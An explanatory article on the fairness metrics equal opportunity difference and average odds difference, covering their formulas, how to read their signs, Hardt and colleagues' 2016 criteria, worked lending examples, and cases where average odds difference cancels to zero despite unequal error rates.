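# Equal Opportunity Difference and Average Odds Difference: What They Measure and What Their Signs Show

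## The two metrics and the error rates behind them

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) and average odds difference (AOD) are numbers that compare a classifier's mistakes about one group of people with its mistakes about another. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank may use one to separate loan applicants who will repay from those who will default. Such a program can be accurate overall and still turn away reliable borrowers from one group far more often than from another. EOD and AOD measure this kind of difference, and their plus or minus sign is meant to show which group is worse off.

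EOD and AOD are fairness metrics. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on bias in AI by two international standards bodies, describes how auditors use such metrics. Before the test, the auditors decide which groups to compare, which metric to apply and how large a difference they will tolerate. They then split the test data by group, calculate the metric for each and compare the results. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed 42 articles relevant to models that predict illness and found 63 fairness metrics, including EOD. EOD and AOD are among the simpler ones, and basic arithmetic on eight counts is enough to calculate both.

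### The table of true and predicted labels

Each person in the test data has two labels. The true label records what happened (the applicant repaid or defaulted), and the predicted label is the classifier's guess. One of the two possible values is the favourable label. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research that calculates fairness metrics. The paper defines the favourable label as the value corresponding to an outcome that gives the recipient an advantage, such as receiving a loan or not being arrested. For the COMPAS data, a set of records about criminal defendants, the favourable label in the paper is "did not recidivate" (did not reoffend).

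With the favourable label as the "positive" one, the two labels give four combinations. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix.

| | Would repay (true label favourable) | Would default (true label unfavourable) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted (predicted favourable) | True positive | False positive |
| Loan refused (predicted unfavourable) | False negative | True negative |

A positive prediction here is good news for the applicant, whereas a positive test in medicine is usually bad news. A false positive is an applicant who gets the loan and does not repay it. A false negative is an applicant who would have repaid the loan but is denied it.

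The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a favourable true label who receive a favourable prediction, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. For a bank, it is the share of applicants who would repay a loan that are given one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with an unfavourable true label who receive a favourable prediction, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. For the bank, it is the share of applicants who would default that are given a loan. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is favourable, so unlike the TPR and FPR, it does not depend on the classifier's predictions.

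These three quantities together fix how often a group gets favourable predictions. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) contains the identity:

share predicted favourable = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Two groups can therefore have the same TPR and FPR but different approval rates, because a larger share of one group would repay. Demographic parity compares approval rates, which reflect this difference in base rates. The difference doesn't affect a comparison of TPRs, which covers only people who would repay, or of FPRs, which covers only people who would default.

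A drawback of both metrics is that they depend on the true labels. Matos and colleagues hold that metrics of this type are justified where one accepts the labels as a fair picture of the population. They prefer metrics that don't use the true labels where those labels may reflect an injustice that the model should not repeat, such as unequal access to health care.

Both metrics compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one. Bellamy and colleagues call a group privileged if it has historically been at a systematic advantage. The analyst chooses which group gets each label and enters both groups in AIF360, which does not check whether the labels fit. The labels also depend on the setting. Bellamy and colleagues treat men as the privileged sex in census data on income, but women as the privileged sex in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Swapping the labels would reverse the sign of the result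 without changing its size.

### The criteria, the formulas and the reading rule

The two metrics derive from two criteria that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, put forward as an alternative to demographic parity. Equal opportunity is the criterion that the TPR is the same in both groups, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds is the criterion that the TPR and the FPR are each the same in both groups. In their notation Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and A the group, and 1 stands for the favourable label:

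- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)
- Equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds thus satisfies equal opportunity too, but not the other way round.

A criterion either holds or fails. Rates measured on real data almost never match to the last decimal, so an auditor also wants to know how far apart they are and in which direction. EOD answers this for equal opportunity with a subtraction, and AOD brings in the second rate that equalized odds requires:

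EOD = TPR of the unprivileged group − TPR of the privileged group

FPR gap = FPR of the unprivileged group − FPR of the privileged group

AOD = ½ × (EOD + FPR gap)

Since every rate lies between 0 and 1, EOD lies between −1 and +1. It reaches −1 if the classifier approves every reliable borrower in the privileged group and none in the unprivileged group. AOD is the mean of two such differences, so it has the same range, but its extremes are harder to reach. It reaches −1 only if the classifier approves everyone in the privileged group and nobody in the unprivileged group, regardless of who would repay.

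AIF360 also has two metrics that are similar to AOD but ignore signs. Average absolute odds difference is the mean of the absolute values of EOD and the FPR gap. Equalized odds difference is the larger of those two absolute values. Both metrics can show that the groups differ, but not which group the difference favours.

Bellamy and colleagues give the same rule in an appendix for interpreting the signed versions of EOD and AOD. A value of 0 means equal benefit for both groups, a negative value means higher benefit for the privileged group, and a positive value means higher benefit for the unprivileged group.

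A higher TPR, the rate EOD compares, benefits a group because more of its members who would repay get a loan. AOD also includes the FPR. Although false positives are mistakes, a higher FPR counts as a benefit when the positive label is favourable, because the people affected receive something good that their true labels did not warrant.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a score. With the favourable label coded as 1 and the unfavourable one as 0, each person's benefit is the predicted label minus the true label, plus 1. A false positive therefore scores 2, a correct prediction 1, and a false negative 0. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the same scale in one of its metrics, described in *Generalized entropy (GE)*. On this scale, if the unprivileged group has the higher FPR, a larger share of its defaulters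 got a better outcome than they deserved, so a positive FPR gap counts in the group's favour.

Speicher and colleagues openly say that their score reflects the individual's interests. A defendant would rather have the low-risk label whether or not it is accurate. Society does better with accurate predictions, and it may care a good deal whether an error releases a dangerous person or detains a harmless one. For the condition that FPRs be equal, the paper uses a different scale, which gives a true negative 1 and a false positive 0. So the reading rule assumes that people want the favourable prediction even when it is wrong. That seems safe for release from jail, but less so for a loan that ends in default, which can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

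If an analyst treats the harmful outcome as the positive one, for instance "will reoffend", the interpretation reverses. A false positive is then a person who the classifier wrongly predicts will reoffend, and a higher FPR is bad for the group that has it.

### A worked example

The documentation for SageMaker Clarify, AWS's tool for detecting bias, includes a small lending example. It gives counts for a "favored" group of 100 people and a "disfavored" group of 50, which correspond to the privileged and unprivileged groups. AWS closed Clarify to new customers in July 2026, and in *Clarify availability change* it advises calculating such metrics directly from each group's counts, which requires no special software.

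| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, approved) | 65 | 20 |
| False negatives (would repay, refused) | 5 | 7 |
| False positives (would default, approved) | 10 | 5 |
| True negatives (would default, refused) | 20 | 18 |
| Base rate | 70/100 = 0.700 | 27/50 = 0.540 |
| TPR | 65/70 = 0.929 | 20/27 = 0.741 |
| FPR | 10/30 = 0.333 | 5/23 = 0.217 |

Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves about 74% in the disfavoured group and 93% in the favoured group, so EOD is 0.741 − 0.929 = −0.188. The bank refuses 7 of the 27 such applicants in the disfavoured group (26%) but only 5 of the 70 in the favoured group (7%), so those in the disfavoured group are more than three times as likely to be refused. If the disfavoured group had the favoured group's TPR, about 25 of the 27 would get loans, instead of 20.

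AWS's *Recall Difference (RD)* gives this result as +0.19 because AWS subtracts in the opposite order ("recall" is another name for TPR). Both values indicate a bias against the disfavoured group.

The FPR gap is 0.217 − 0.333 = −0.116. Among applicants who would default, a third of the favoured group get a loan anyway, against a little over a fifth of the disfavoured group. AWS's *Specificity difference (SD)* measures the same gap using specificity, the share of true defaulters whom the classifier correctly turns down, or 1 minus the FPR. Specificity is 0.783 in the disfavoured group and 0.667 in the favoured group. AWS describes the difference of 0.116 as a bias against the disfavoured group, since that group gets fewer false positives. This interpretation depends on the assumption that getting a loan is a benefit, even for someone who would default. The classifier is better at recognising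 defaulters in the disfavoured group, which is a disadvantage only from the defaulters' point of view.

AOD is the average of −0.188 and −0.116, which is −0.152. Each applicant either would repay or would default, so no applicant faces this average gap directly. It can be interpreted as the result of tossing a fair coin to choose between reliable borrowers and defaulters, then drawing one applicant of that kind at random from each group. Averaged over the two outcomes of the toss, the applicant from the disfavoured group is about 15 percentage points less likely to have a loan. AOD gives the two kinds of applicant equal weight, even though reliable borrowers make up 70% of the favoured group and 54% of the disfavoured group.

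By the reading rule, both EOD and AOD show higher benefit for the privileged group. In this example, the two underlying gaps also have the same sign, so AOD has the same magnitude as the average absolute odds difference, 0.152. The equalized odds difference is 0.188.

The difference in approval rates is larger than any of these. The bank approves 75 of 100 applicants in the favoured group and 25 of 50 in the disfavoured group, a gap of 25 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the groups' different base rates. If the classifier had approved the disfavoured group's reliable borrowers and defaulters at the same rates as the favoured group's, EOD and AOD would both be zero, but the bank would still have approved only about 65% of the disfavoured group, leaving a gap of roughly 10 points.

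The sign depends on choices that the number alone does not show, above all the order of subtraction. Researchers can misread it even after stating that order. In *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026) define EOD as the unprivileged group's TPR minus the privileged group's, but then interpret a positive value as an advantage for the privileged group. In AOD, a negative EOD and a positive FPR gap can cancel, giving a value of zero for two groups that differ on both rates.

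## The 2016 argument for equal opportunity and equalized odds

EOD and AOD add a size and a sign to criteria that were originally pass-or-fail. Hardt and colleagues wanted a definition of non-discrimination for supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. They first considered two existing ideas and rejected both.

One idea was to delete race, sex and similar attributes from the data. This fails because the remaining features together often reveal the deleted attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook that Hardt later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to a single website is a poor predictor of someone's sex, but many visits together can predict it well. A classifier trained without the attribute can therefore make much the same decisions as one trained with it. The other idea was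 demographic parity.

### Two objections to demographic parity

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, a point it credits to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, even if it chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in another. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on one of the groups.

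The lending example in the previous section had a favoured group of 100 applicants, 70 of whom would repay, and a disfavoured group of 50, 27 of whom would repay. Suppose the bank approves 50 of the 70 reliable borrowers in the favoured group and no defaulters, then picks 25 people from the disfavoured group by lot. It approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But reliable borrowers have a 71% chance of a loan in the favoured group and a 50% chance in the disfavoured group, while the chances for defaulters are 0% and 50%. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen group will then perform worse and so acquire a bad track record, which is a further harm.

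They also object that demographic parity can rule out perfect predictions. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 70% of the favoured group and 54% of the disfavoured group. To equalise those shares, it would have to refuse some reliable borrowers or lend to some defaulters. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, Hardt (2016) notes that heart failure is substantially more common in men than in women, so predicting it without any correlation with sex would be neither realistic nor desirable.

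Hardt and colleagues think that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match what happened. This argument is less persuasive if past injustice shaped what happened, for example if one group defaults more often because its members have been paid less for the same work.

### The two criteria

Equalized odds, in the paper's general form, requires the prediction Ŷ and the group A to be independent conditional on the true outcome Y. This means that if you know whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group does not help you guess the bank's decision. With two possible outcomes, the condition is equivalent to equal TPRs and equal FPRs across groups. It also applies to numerical scores and to outcomes with more than two values.

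This deals with both objections. Careless selection in one group produces a difference in TPR or FPR, and a perfect predictor always passes, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group.

Equal opportunity is a relaxation of equalized odds. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" notes that one outcome is often the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan, being admitted to a college or receiving a promotion, and applies the condition only to people with that outcome. In lending, the criterion places no requirement on how a bank treats people who would default. The paper relaxes the condition mainly because a weaker one leaves the bank more room to make accurate or profitable decisions.

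EOD subtracts one side of the equal opportunity equation from the other, so it is zero exactly when equal opportunity holds. AOD is zero whenever equalized odds holds, but it can also be zero when equalized odds fails, because its two gaps can cancel.

The paper defines no signed score. Its criteria treat the groups symmetrically, so exchanging A = 0 and A = 1 leaves the equations unchanged. Later tools such as AIF360 added the privileged group, the order of subtraction and the rule for reading the sign.

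Researchers in educational testing had described both criteria some forty years earlier. In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole proposed an "equal opportunity model" for college admissions and hiring. Under this model, applicants who could succeed should have the same probability of selection in every group, which means equal TPRs. Cole set a separate test cutoff for each group and argued that this places the burden of improving predictions on the institution. In one of her hypothetical cases, about 16% of minority applicants could succeed, but the usual method of choosing the highest predicted performers admitted none of them. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, confirm that the definition in Cole's 1973 work is identical to equal opportunity. They trace equalized odds to a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick,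 who described the condition but did not recommend it. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, this line of research had largely died out by the end of the 1970s, partly because nobody could say when one definition was preferable to another.

### Repairing a yes-or-no classifier

Hardt and colleagues also show how to make an existing classifier satisfy either criterion. They leave the classifier as it is and adjust its predictions afterwards, using only the prediction, the person's group and chance. For each group, the bank sets two probabilities: p is the chance of a loan for an applicant whom the classifier approves, and q is the chance of a loan for an applicant whom it refuses. The group's new rates are then

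new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

Each group is a point on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 leaves the group where it was. If both are 0, the bank refuses everyone and the group moves to (0, 0). If both are 1, the bank approves everyone and the group moves to (1, 1). Setting p = 0 and q = 1 reverses every prediction. These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the bank can reach any point inside it, but none outside, by varying p and q.

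For equalized odds, both groups must end up at the same point, so that point has to lie in both parallelograms. For equal opportunity, the groups only have to be at the same height. Many solutions are possible, including useless ones such as refusing everybody. To choose between them, the bank sets a cost for each kind of error and finds the four probabilities, two per group, that minimise the expected cost. The cost and the rates are all linear in those probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Equalized odds adds two equations to the program, and equal opportunity adds one.

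The results can be very different in the lending example. If both kinds of error cost the same, the following solutions have the lowest total cost.

| | Original classifier | Repaired for equal opportunity | Repaired for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, favoured group | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.759 |
| TPR, disfavoured group | 0.741 | 0.929 | 0.759 |
| FPR, favoured group | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.272 |
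| FPR, disfavoured group | 0.217 | 0.784 | 0.272 |
| Expected errors among 150 applicants | 27 | 35 | 38 |

To achieve equal opportunity, the bank keeps the classifier's decisions for the favoured group and gives loans to a random 72% of the disfavoured applicants the classifier refused. This makes EOD zero, but defaulters in the disfavoured group are more than twice as likely to get a loan as defaulters in the favoured group.

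To satisfy equalized odds, the bank refuses a random 18% of the favoured applicants whom the classifier approved, and approves a random 7% of the disfavoured applicants whom the classifier refused. This closes both gaps, but mostly by denying loans to reliable borrowers in the favoured group. Of the 70 reliable borrowers in that group, the number who get loans falls from 65 to about 53, while in the disfavoured group it rises only from 20 to about 20.5.

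The assumed costs also matter. If lending to a defaulter cost about four and a half times as much as refusing a reliable borrower, the cheapest way to achieve equal opportunity would be to lower the favoured group's TPR to 74% and leave the disfavoured group's unchanged. An EOD of zero can therefore result from helping the disfavoured group or from harming the favoured one.

### Thresholds for scores

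Lenders often work with a score rather than a yes-or-no prediction, and approve everyone above a threshold. As the threshold falls, the TPR and FPR both rise, tracing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each group has its own ROC curve.

If the bank has a score, it can satisfy equal opportunity without randomisation. It picks a TPR, say 80%, and finds the threshold in each group that approves 80% of the people who would repay. If the curves are continuous, such a threshold always exists. The two thresholds will usually differ, and so will the resulting FPRs, which the criterion allows. A yes-or-no classifier has no threshold to adjust, so the equal opportunity repair in the table had to use randomisation.

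Equalized odds usually needs randomisation, even with a score. The groups must have the same TPR and the same FPR, so with one threshold per group the bank needs a point that lies on both curves. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody, and a crossing elsewhere may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. The bank can instead use two thresholds in a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and drawing lots for those in between. This moves the group off its curve to a point below it that the other group can also reach. Under equalized odds, the bank can therefore do no better for any group than it can for the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst.

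The method requires only aggregate statistics, so a bank can use it on a score whose inner workings are secret. Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the repaired classifier is close to the best that satisfies the criterion. But they recommend the method only when better features and more data are no longer an option. *Classification* notes the common objection that the method openly sets different standards for different groups. Other researchers have since tested the method in experiments.

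### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied their criteria to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The data came from the Federal Reserve, whose staff had matched anonymous credit records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration for a report to Congress. Some records were incomplete, and *Classification* counts 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome in the four racial groups the study compared: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

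A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. This is a broad definition. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. The paper uses this broad definition because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

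They then imagined a lender that makes money only where at least 82% of borrowers do not default, so a loan to a defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a reliable borrower. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules. The last column of the table gives the sign EOD would have with Black applicants as the unprivileged group and white applicants as the privileged group.

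| Rule | What the lender must equalise | Share of maximum profit | Sign of EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% | Negative |
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% | Negative |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters approved | 92.8% | Zero |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters approved | 80.2% | Zero |
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants approved | 69.8% | Positive |

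Under the race-blind threshold, Black people who would not default found it significantly harder to qualify for a loan than other non-defaulters did, but under demographic parity they found it easier. The scores, people and outcomes were the same in both cases, so the lender's choice of thresholds alone changed the sign of the equal opportunity difference. This is an early example of a fairness intervention that overshoots. Demographic parity equalizes overall approval rates, and when a smaller share of a group would repay, that can require approving the group's reliable borrowers more often than everyone else's.

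A reversal can happen even if the groups are equally likely to repay. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulated a bank whose "blue" and "orange" applicants had the same repayment rate but different score distributions. Among applicants who would repay, using one threshold for everyone disadvantaged the orange group, while demographic parity disadvantaged the blue group.

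The profit figures are less general than the sign change. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, equal opportunity was slightly less profitable than demographic parity, whereas in the credit study it was more profitable. *Classification* uses the same credit data but leaves out the profit figures for two reasons. The assumed costs are fairly arbitrary, and nobody can retrain the score to suit each rule with only aggregate statistics, so the calculation may make the fairness rules look more expensive than they need to be. Only two parts of the profit ranking hold for any data. A lender free to set any thresholds earns at least as much as one under a constraint, and equal opportunity costs the lender no more than equalized odds, which includes the equal opportunity requirement.

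The study explains why equalized odds was so expensive for the lender. The score predicted default most accurately for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender could use that accuracy to screen out white defaulters, so minority defaulters got loans more easily than white ones. EOD is zero for the minority groups, but the FPR gap is positive. AOD is therefore positive too, which by the usual reading rule means a higher benefit for these groups. Under equalized odds, the lender had to give up its better screening of white applicants. It also lent more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

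Hardt and colleagues see the extra loans to minority defaulters as a sensible incentive for lenders. A lender that maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and reliable borrowers in that group then miss out on loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in that group as in others, and to bear the cost of any defaulters it approves in the process. The lender can reduce that cost by improving its predictions, which the applicants cannot do.

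### What the authors claimed for their criteria

A classifier may be unfair even if it satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds, and may be fair even if it violates them, according to a paragraph in the paper's conclusion headed "Measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". The paper presents the criteria as a way to find possible problems, which people who know the field then have to investigate.

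The caution is needed because the criteria depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and the groups. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proves that two quite different causal stories can produce identical data of this kind. The paper deliberately accepts this limitation because outsiders often cannot see how a commercial score works, and because judging individual features requires assumptions it seeks to avoid. It also warns that the true labels may themselves be unreliable or biased. The conference version acknowledges a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that equalized odds conflicts with calibration, the property that a score matches the actual rate of repayment in each group.

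## What the signs can and cannot show, worked out mathematically

AOD averages two gaps, so very different situations can produce the same value. Let a be EOD and b be the FPR gap. In the lending example, a is −0.188 and b is −0.116.

### Four summary numbers from two gaps

AOD is by definition the mean of the two gaps:

AOD = ½ × (a + b)

A companion number comes from balanced accuracy. This is the mean of the share of reliable borrowers whom the classifier approves (the TPR) and the share of defaulters whom it refuses (1 − FPR). A bank that approves people by lot has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however many it approves. The balanced accuracy gap is the unprivileged group's figure minus the privileged group's. The 1s cancel, which leaves half the difference between a and b:

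balanced accuracy gap = ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR) for the unprivileged group − ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR) for the privileged group = ½ × (a − b)

AOD thus measures how much the classifier favors the unprivileged group, and the balanced accuracy gap measures how much better it separates reliable borrowers from defaulters in that group than in the privileged group. Adding the two numbers gives the original gap a, and subtracting the balanced accuracy gap from AOD gives the original gap b.

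The two unsigned metrics in AIF360 also follow from this pair. If a and b have the same sign, their sizes add up to the size of a + b, which is at least as large as the size of a − b. If they have opposite signs, their sizes add up to the size of a − b, which is then at least as large as the size of a + b. Halving gives

average absolute odds difference = the larger of |AOD| and |balanced accuracy gap|

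The equalized odds difference is the larger of |a| and |b|. Since a is AOD plus the balanced accuracy gap and b is AOD minus it, one of the two always combines the full sizes of both numbers:

equalized odds difference = |AOD| + |balanced accuracy gap|

In the lending example, balanced accuracy is 0.762 in the disfavoured group and 0.798 in the favoured group, a gap of −0.036. AOD is −0.152. The larger of the two absolute values is 0.152 and their sum is 0.188, which match the values calculated earlier.

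Equalized odds requires a and b both to be zero, so AOD and the balanced accuracy gap must both be zero. An AOD of zero on its own guarantees only that a + b is zero. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) note in *FairBalance* that an AOD of zero and an EOD of zero are together enough for equalized odds, because if a and a + b are both zero, b must be zero too.

### The four sign patterns

If neither gap is zero, there are four possible combinations of signs.

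| a (EOD) | b (FPR gap) | Reliable borrowers do better in the | Defaulters get more loans in the | AOD | Balanced accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | privileged group | privileged group | Negative | Any sign |
| + | + | unprivileged group | unprivileged group | Positive | Any sign |
| − | + | privileged group | unprivileged group | Any sign | Negative |
| + | − | unprivileged group | privileged group | Any sign | Positive |

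When both gaps are negative, as in the lending example, the unprivileged group gets fewer favourable predictions whether or not its members deserve them. The group is disadvantaged in the plainest sense, because its members would have had a better chance of a loan in the other group, whatever their true label. When both gaps are positive, the same is true of the privileged group. In both cases EOD and AOD have the same sign, so the rule that Bellamy and colleagues give for reading them leads to the same answer for both metrics.

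When a is negative and b is positive, the classifier separates reliable borrowers from defaulters less well in the unprivileged group. Reliable borrowers in that group lose loans they would have repaid, while its defaulters get loans more easily than defaulters in the privileged group. The group's reliable borrowers are disadvantaged because being creditworthy improves their chances less, although the group as a whole may get as many loans as before. When a is positive and b is negative, the privileged group's reliable borrowers have this disadvantage.

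*Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with an orange and a blue group. The TPR is 0.7 for orange and 0.4 for blue, and the FPR is 0.2 for orange and 0.4 for blue. With blue as the unprivileged group, the TPR difference a is −0.3 and the FPR difference b is +0.2, so AOD is only −0.05. The balanced accuracy gap is −0.25. Because the blue group's TPR and FPR are equal, a blue applicant has a 40% chance of approval whether or not they would repay. The classifier is therefore no better than chance at identifying which blue applicants would repay, but the AOD of −0.05 gives little indication of this.

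AOD can even have the wrong sign for reliable borrowers. The bank in the previous section chose carefully in the favoured group and by lot in the disfavoured one, so a is −0.214, b is +0.500 and AOD is +0.143. By the reading rule, the disfavoured group benefits more. But Hardt and colleagues used this kind of selection as an example of unfairness, and the negative EOD is consistent with that. EOD and AOD have opposite signs whenever a and b have opposite signs and b is larger in magnitude.

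What a bank could do about the gaps also depends on their signs. If the bank uses a score with the same ROC curve in both groups but sets a higher threshold for one, that group's TPR and FPR both fall. Unequal thresholds alone can therefore produce two gaps with the same sign, but not gaps with opposite signs, because TPR and FPR rise together along a single curve. If a is negative and b is positive, lowering the unprivileged group's threshold closes the gap for reliable borrowers but widens the gap for defaulters. To close both without making predictions worse for the privileged group, the bank needs better information about the unprivileged group.

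It is debatable which pattern is worse. In *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) compare |a| + |b| with |a − b|. If the two are equal, one group has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR. If |a| + |b| is much larger, one group gets more favourable predictions whether they are right or wrong, which Jang and colleagues consider more unfair. The difference between |a| + |b| and |a − b| is twice the smaller gap when the signs match, and zero when they differ. Their view makes sense if the main worry is favouritism, but it is harder to accept for the blue group above, where approval has nothing to do with whether a person would repay.

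### When AOD is zero and equalized odds fails

Suppose each group contains 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default.

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reliable borrowers approved | 80 | 70 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 20 |
| All approvals | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 50 |

EOD is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and the FPR gap is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10. AOD, the mean of the two, is 0. The classifier violates both conditions of equalized odds and makes two-thirds more mistakes about the unprivileged group than about the privileged group. The balanced accuracy gap, the average absolute odds difference and the equalized odds difference all have an absolute value of 0.10.

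This example disproves the statement in AIF360's documentation of AOD that "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." The same sentence appears in the entry for the absolute version, where it is correct because two absolute values average zero only if both are zero. The entry for the signed version needs a weaker claim, such as that equalized odds implies an AOD of zero. IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a page of product documentation, makes the same error in stating that at 0 "Both groups have equal odds". In April 2024 a user complained in AIF360's *Issues* that the toolkit wrongly presents AOD as a relaxation of equalized odds.

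The error also appears in a survey, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which counted 90 uses of equal opportunity and 52 of equalized odds as metrics in the literature. Its formula for equalized odds is a + b, or twice AOD, so two gaps with opposite signs can cancel and give zero even when equalized odds does not hold.

Developers of Fairlearn, another open-source fairness toolkit, noticed this cancellation when a contributor proposed adding an average odds metric. In the discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*, one developer pointed out that AIF360's definition lets TPR and FPR differences with opposite signs cancel, whereas Fairlearn takes absolute values first. Another was surprised, since the reason to look at TPR and FPR separately is to avoid this cancellation.

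Cancellation also occurs in practice, and some training methods produce it. Yu and colleagues weight the training examples so that the favourable and unfavourable labels carry equal total weight within every group. A logistic regression trained on such data has errors that balance out in each group, provided the groups don't interfere with each other during training. As a result, the average scores of people with the favourable label and people with the unfavourable label add up to 1 in every group. This makes a score-based version of AOD zero, but the averages can still differ between groups. They could be 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.7 and 0.3 in another.

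One of the eight datasets used by Yu and colleagues is about bank marketing and compares people over 25, the privileged group, with younger people. On the training data, the median size over 30 runs was 0.00 for AOD and 0.07 for EOD. If the TPRs differ by 7 percentage points and AOD is zero, the FPRs must differ by about 7 points in the opposite direction. They accurately describe a zero AOD as a partial condition for equalized odds.

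*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* proves that a zero AOD puts no limit on EOD. Suppose half the people in each of two groups would repay a loan. In one group, a bank approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default. In the other, it approves everyone who would default and no one who would repay. The bank approves half of each group and AOD is zero, but EOD has a size of 1, the largest possible. Less extreme versions of this example give every value of EOD between −1 and +1, with AOD still zero.

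Other values of AOD limit EOD only loosely. Since a = 2 × AOD − b and b lies between −1 and 1, EOD is guaranteed to have the same sign as AOD only if AOD is above 0.5 or below −0.5. None of the lending examples here has an AOD close to either threshold.

### AOD as a gap in approval rates

AOD is the gap in approval rates that the bank would have if half of each group would repay and the TPRs and FPRs stayed as they are. At a base rate of 50%, a group's approval rate is ½ × (TPR + FPR). Subtracting the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's gives ½ × (a + b), which is AOD.

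For real base rates, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* splits the approval gap into three parts. With the unprivileged group's base rate written as u and the privileged group's as p, the formula is

approval gap = u × a + (1 − u) × b + (u − p) × (TPR − FPR of the privileged group)

In the lending example, u is 0.54 and p is 0.70. The gap of −0.25 is the sum of −0.101 from the difference in TPR, −0.053 from the difference in FPR and −0.095 from the difference in base rates. This split weights the error-rate gaps by the unprivileged group's base rate. Using the privileged group's base rate instead would change the parts slightly but not the total.

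The formula also shows that approval rates can differ when AOD is zero, even if the groups have the same base rate. In the cancellation example, suppose that only 10% of each group would repay. The bank would then approve 25% of the unprivileged group and 17% of the privileged group. If 90% would repay, it would approve 65% of the unprivileged group and 73% of the privileged group. Each group's error rates are the same in both cases, so AOD stays zero, but the approval gap changes sign with the base rate.

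### Swapping the favourable label or the groups

Now suppose an analyst codes default as the positive label, so that a "positive" prediction means a refusal. The new TPR is the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses, which is 1 minus the old FPR. The new FPR is the share of reliable borrowers whom it refuses, or 1 minus the old TPR. The gaps change accordingly:

new a = (1 − old FPR of the unprivileged group) − (1 − old FPR of the privileged group) = −b

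new b = (1 − old TPR of the unprivileged group) − (1 − old TPR of the privileged group) = −a

new AOD = ½ × (−b − a) = −AOD

If the positive label is switched from the favorable outcome to the unfavorable one, AOD keeps its size but reverses its sign. A higher rate is now unfavorable, so the analyst also has to reverse the rule for reading the sign, and the conclusion stays the same. The balanced accuracy gap doesn't change.

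EOD becomes −b, which compares defaulters instead of reliable borrowers. In the lending example it changes from −0.188 to +0.116, and in the cancellation example it stays at −0.10. An analyst who knows only the old EOD can't work out the new one, so a published EOD means little without a statement of which label is positive.

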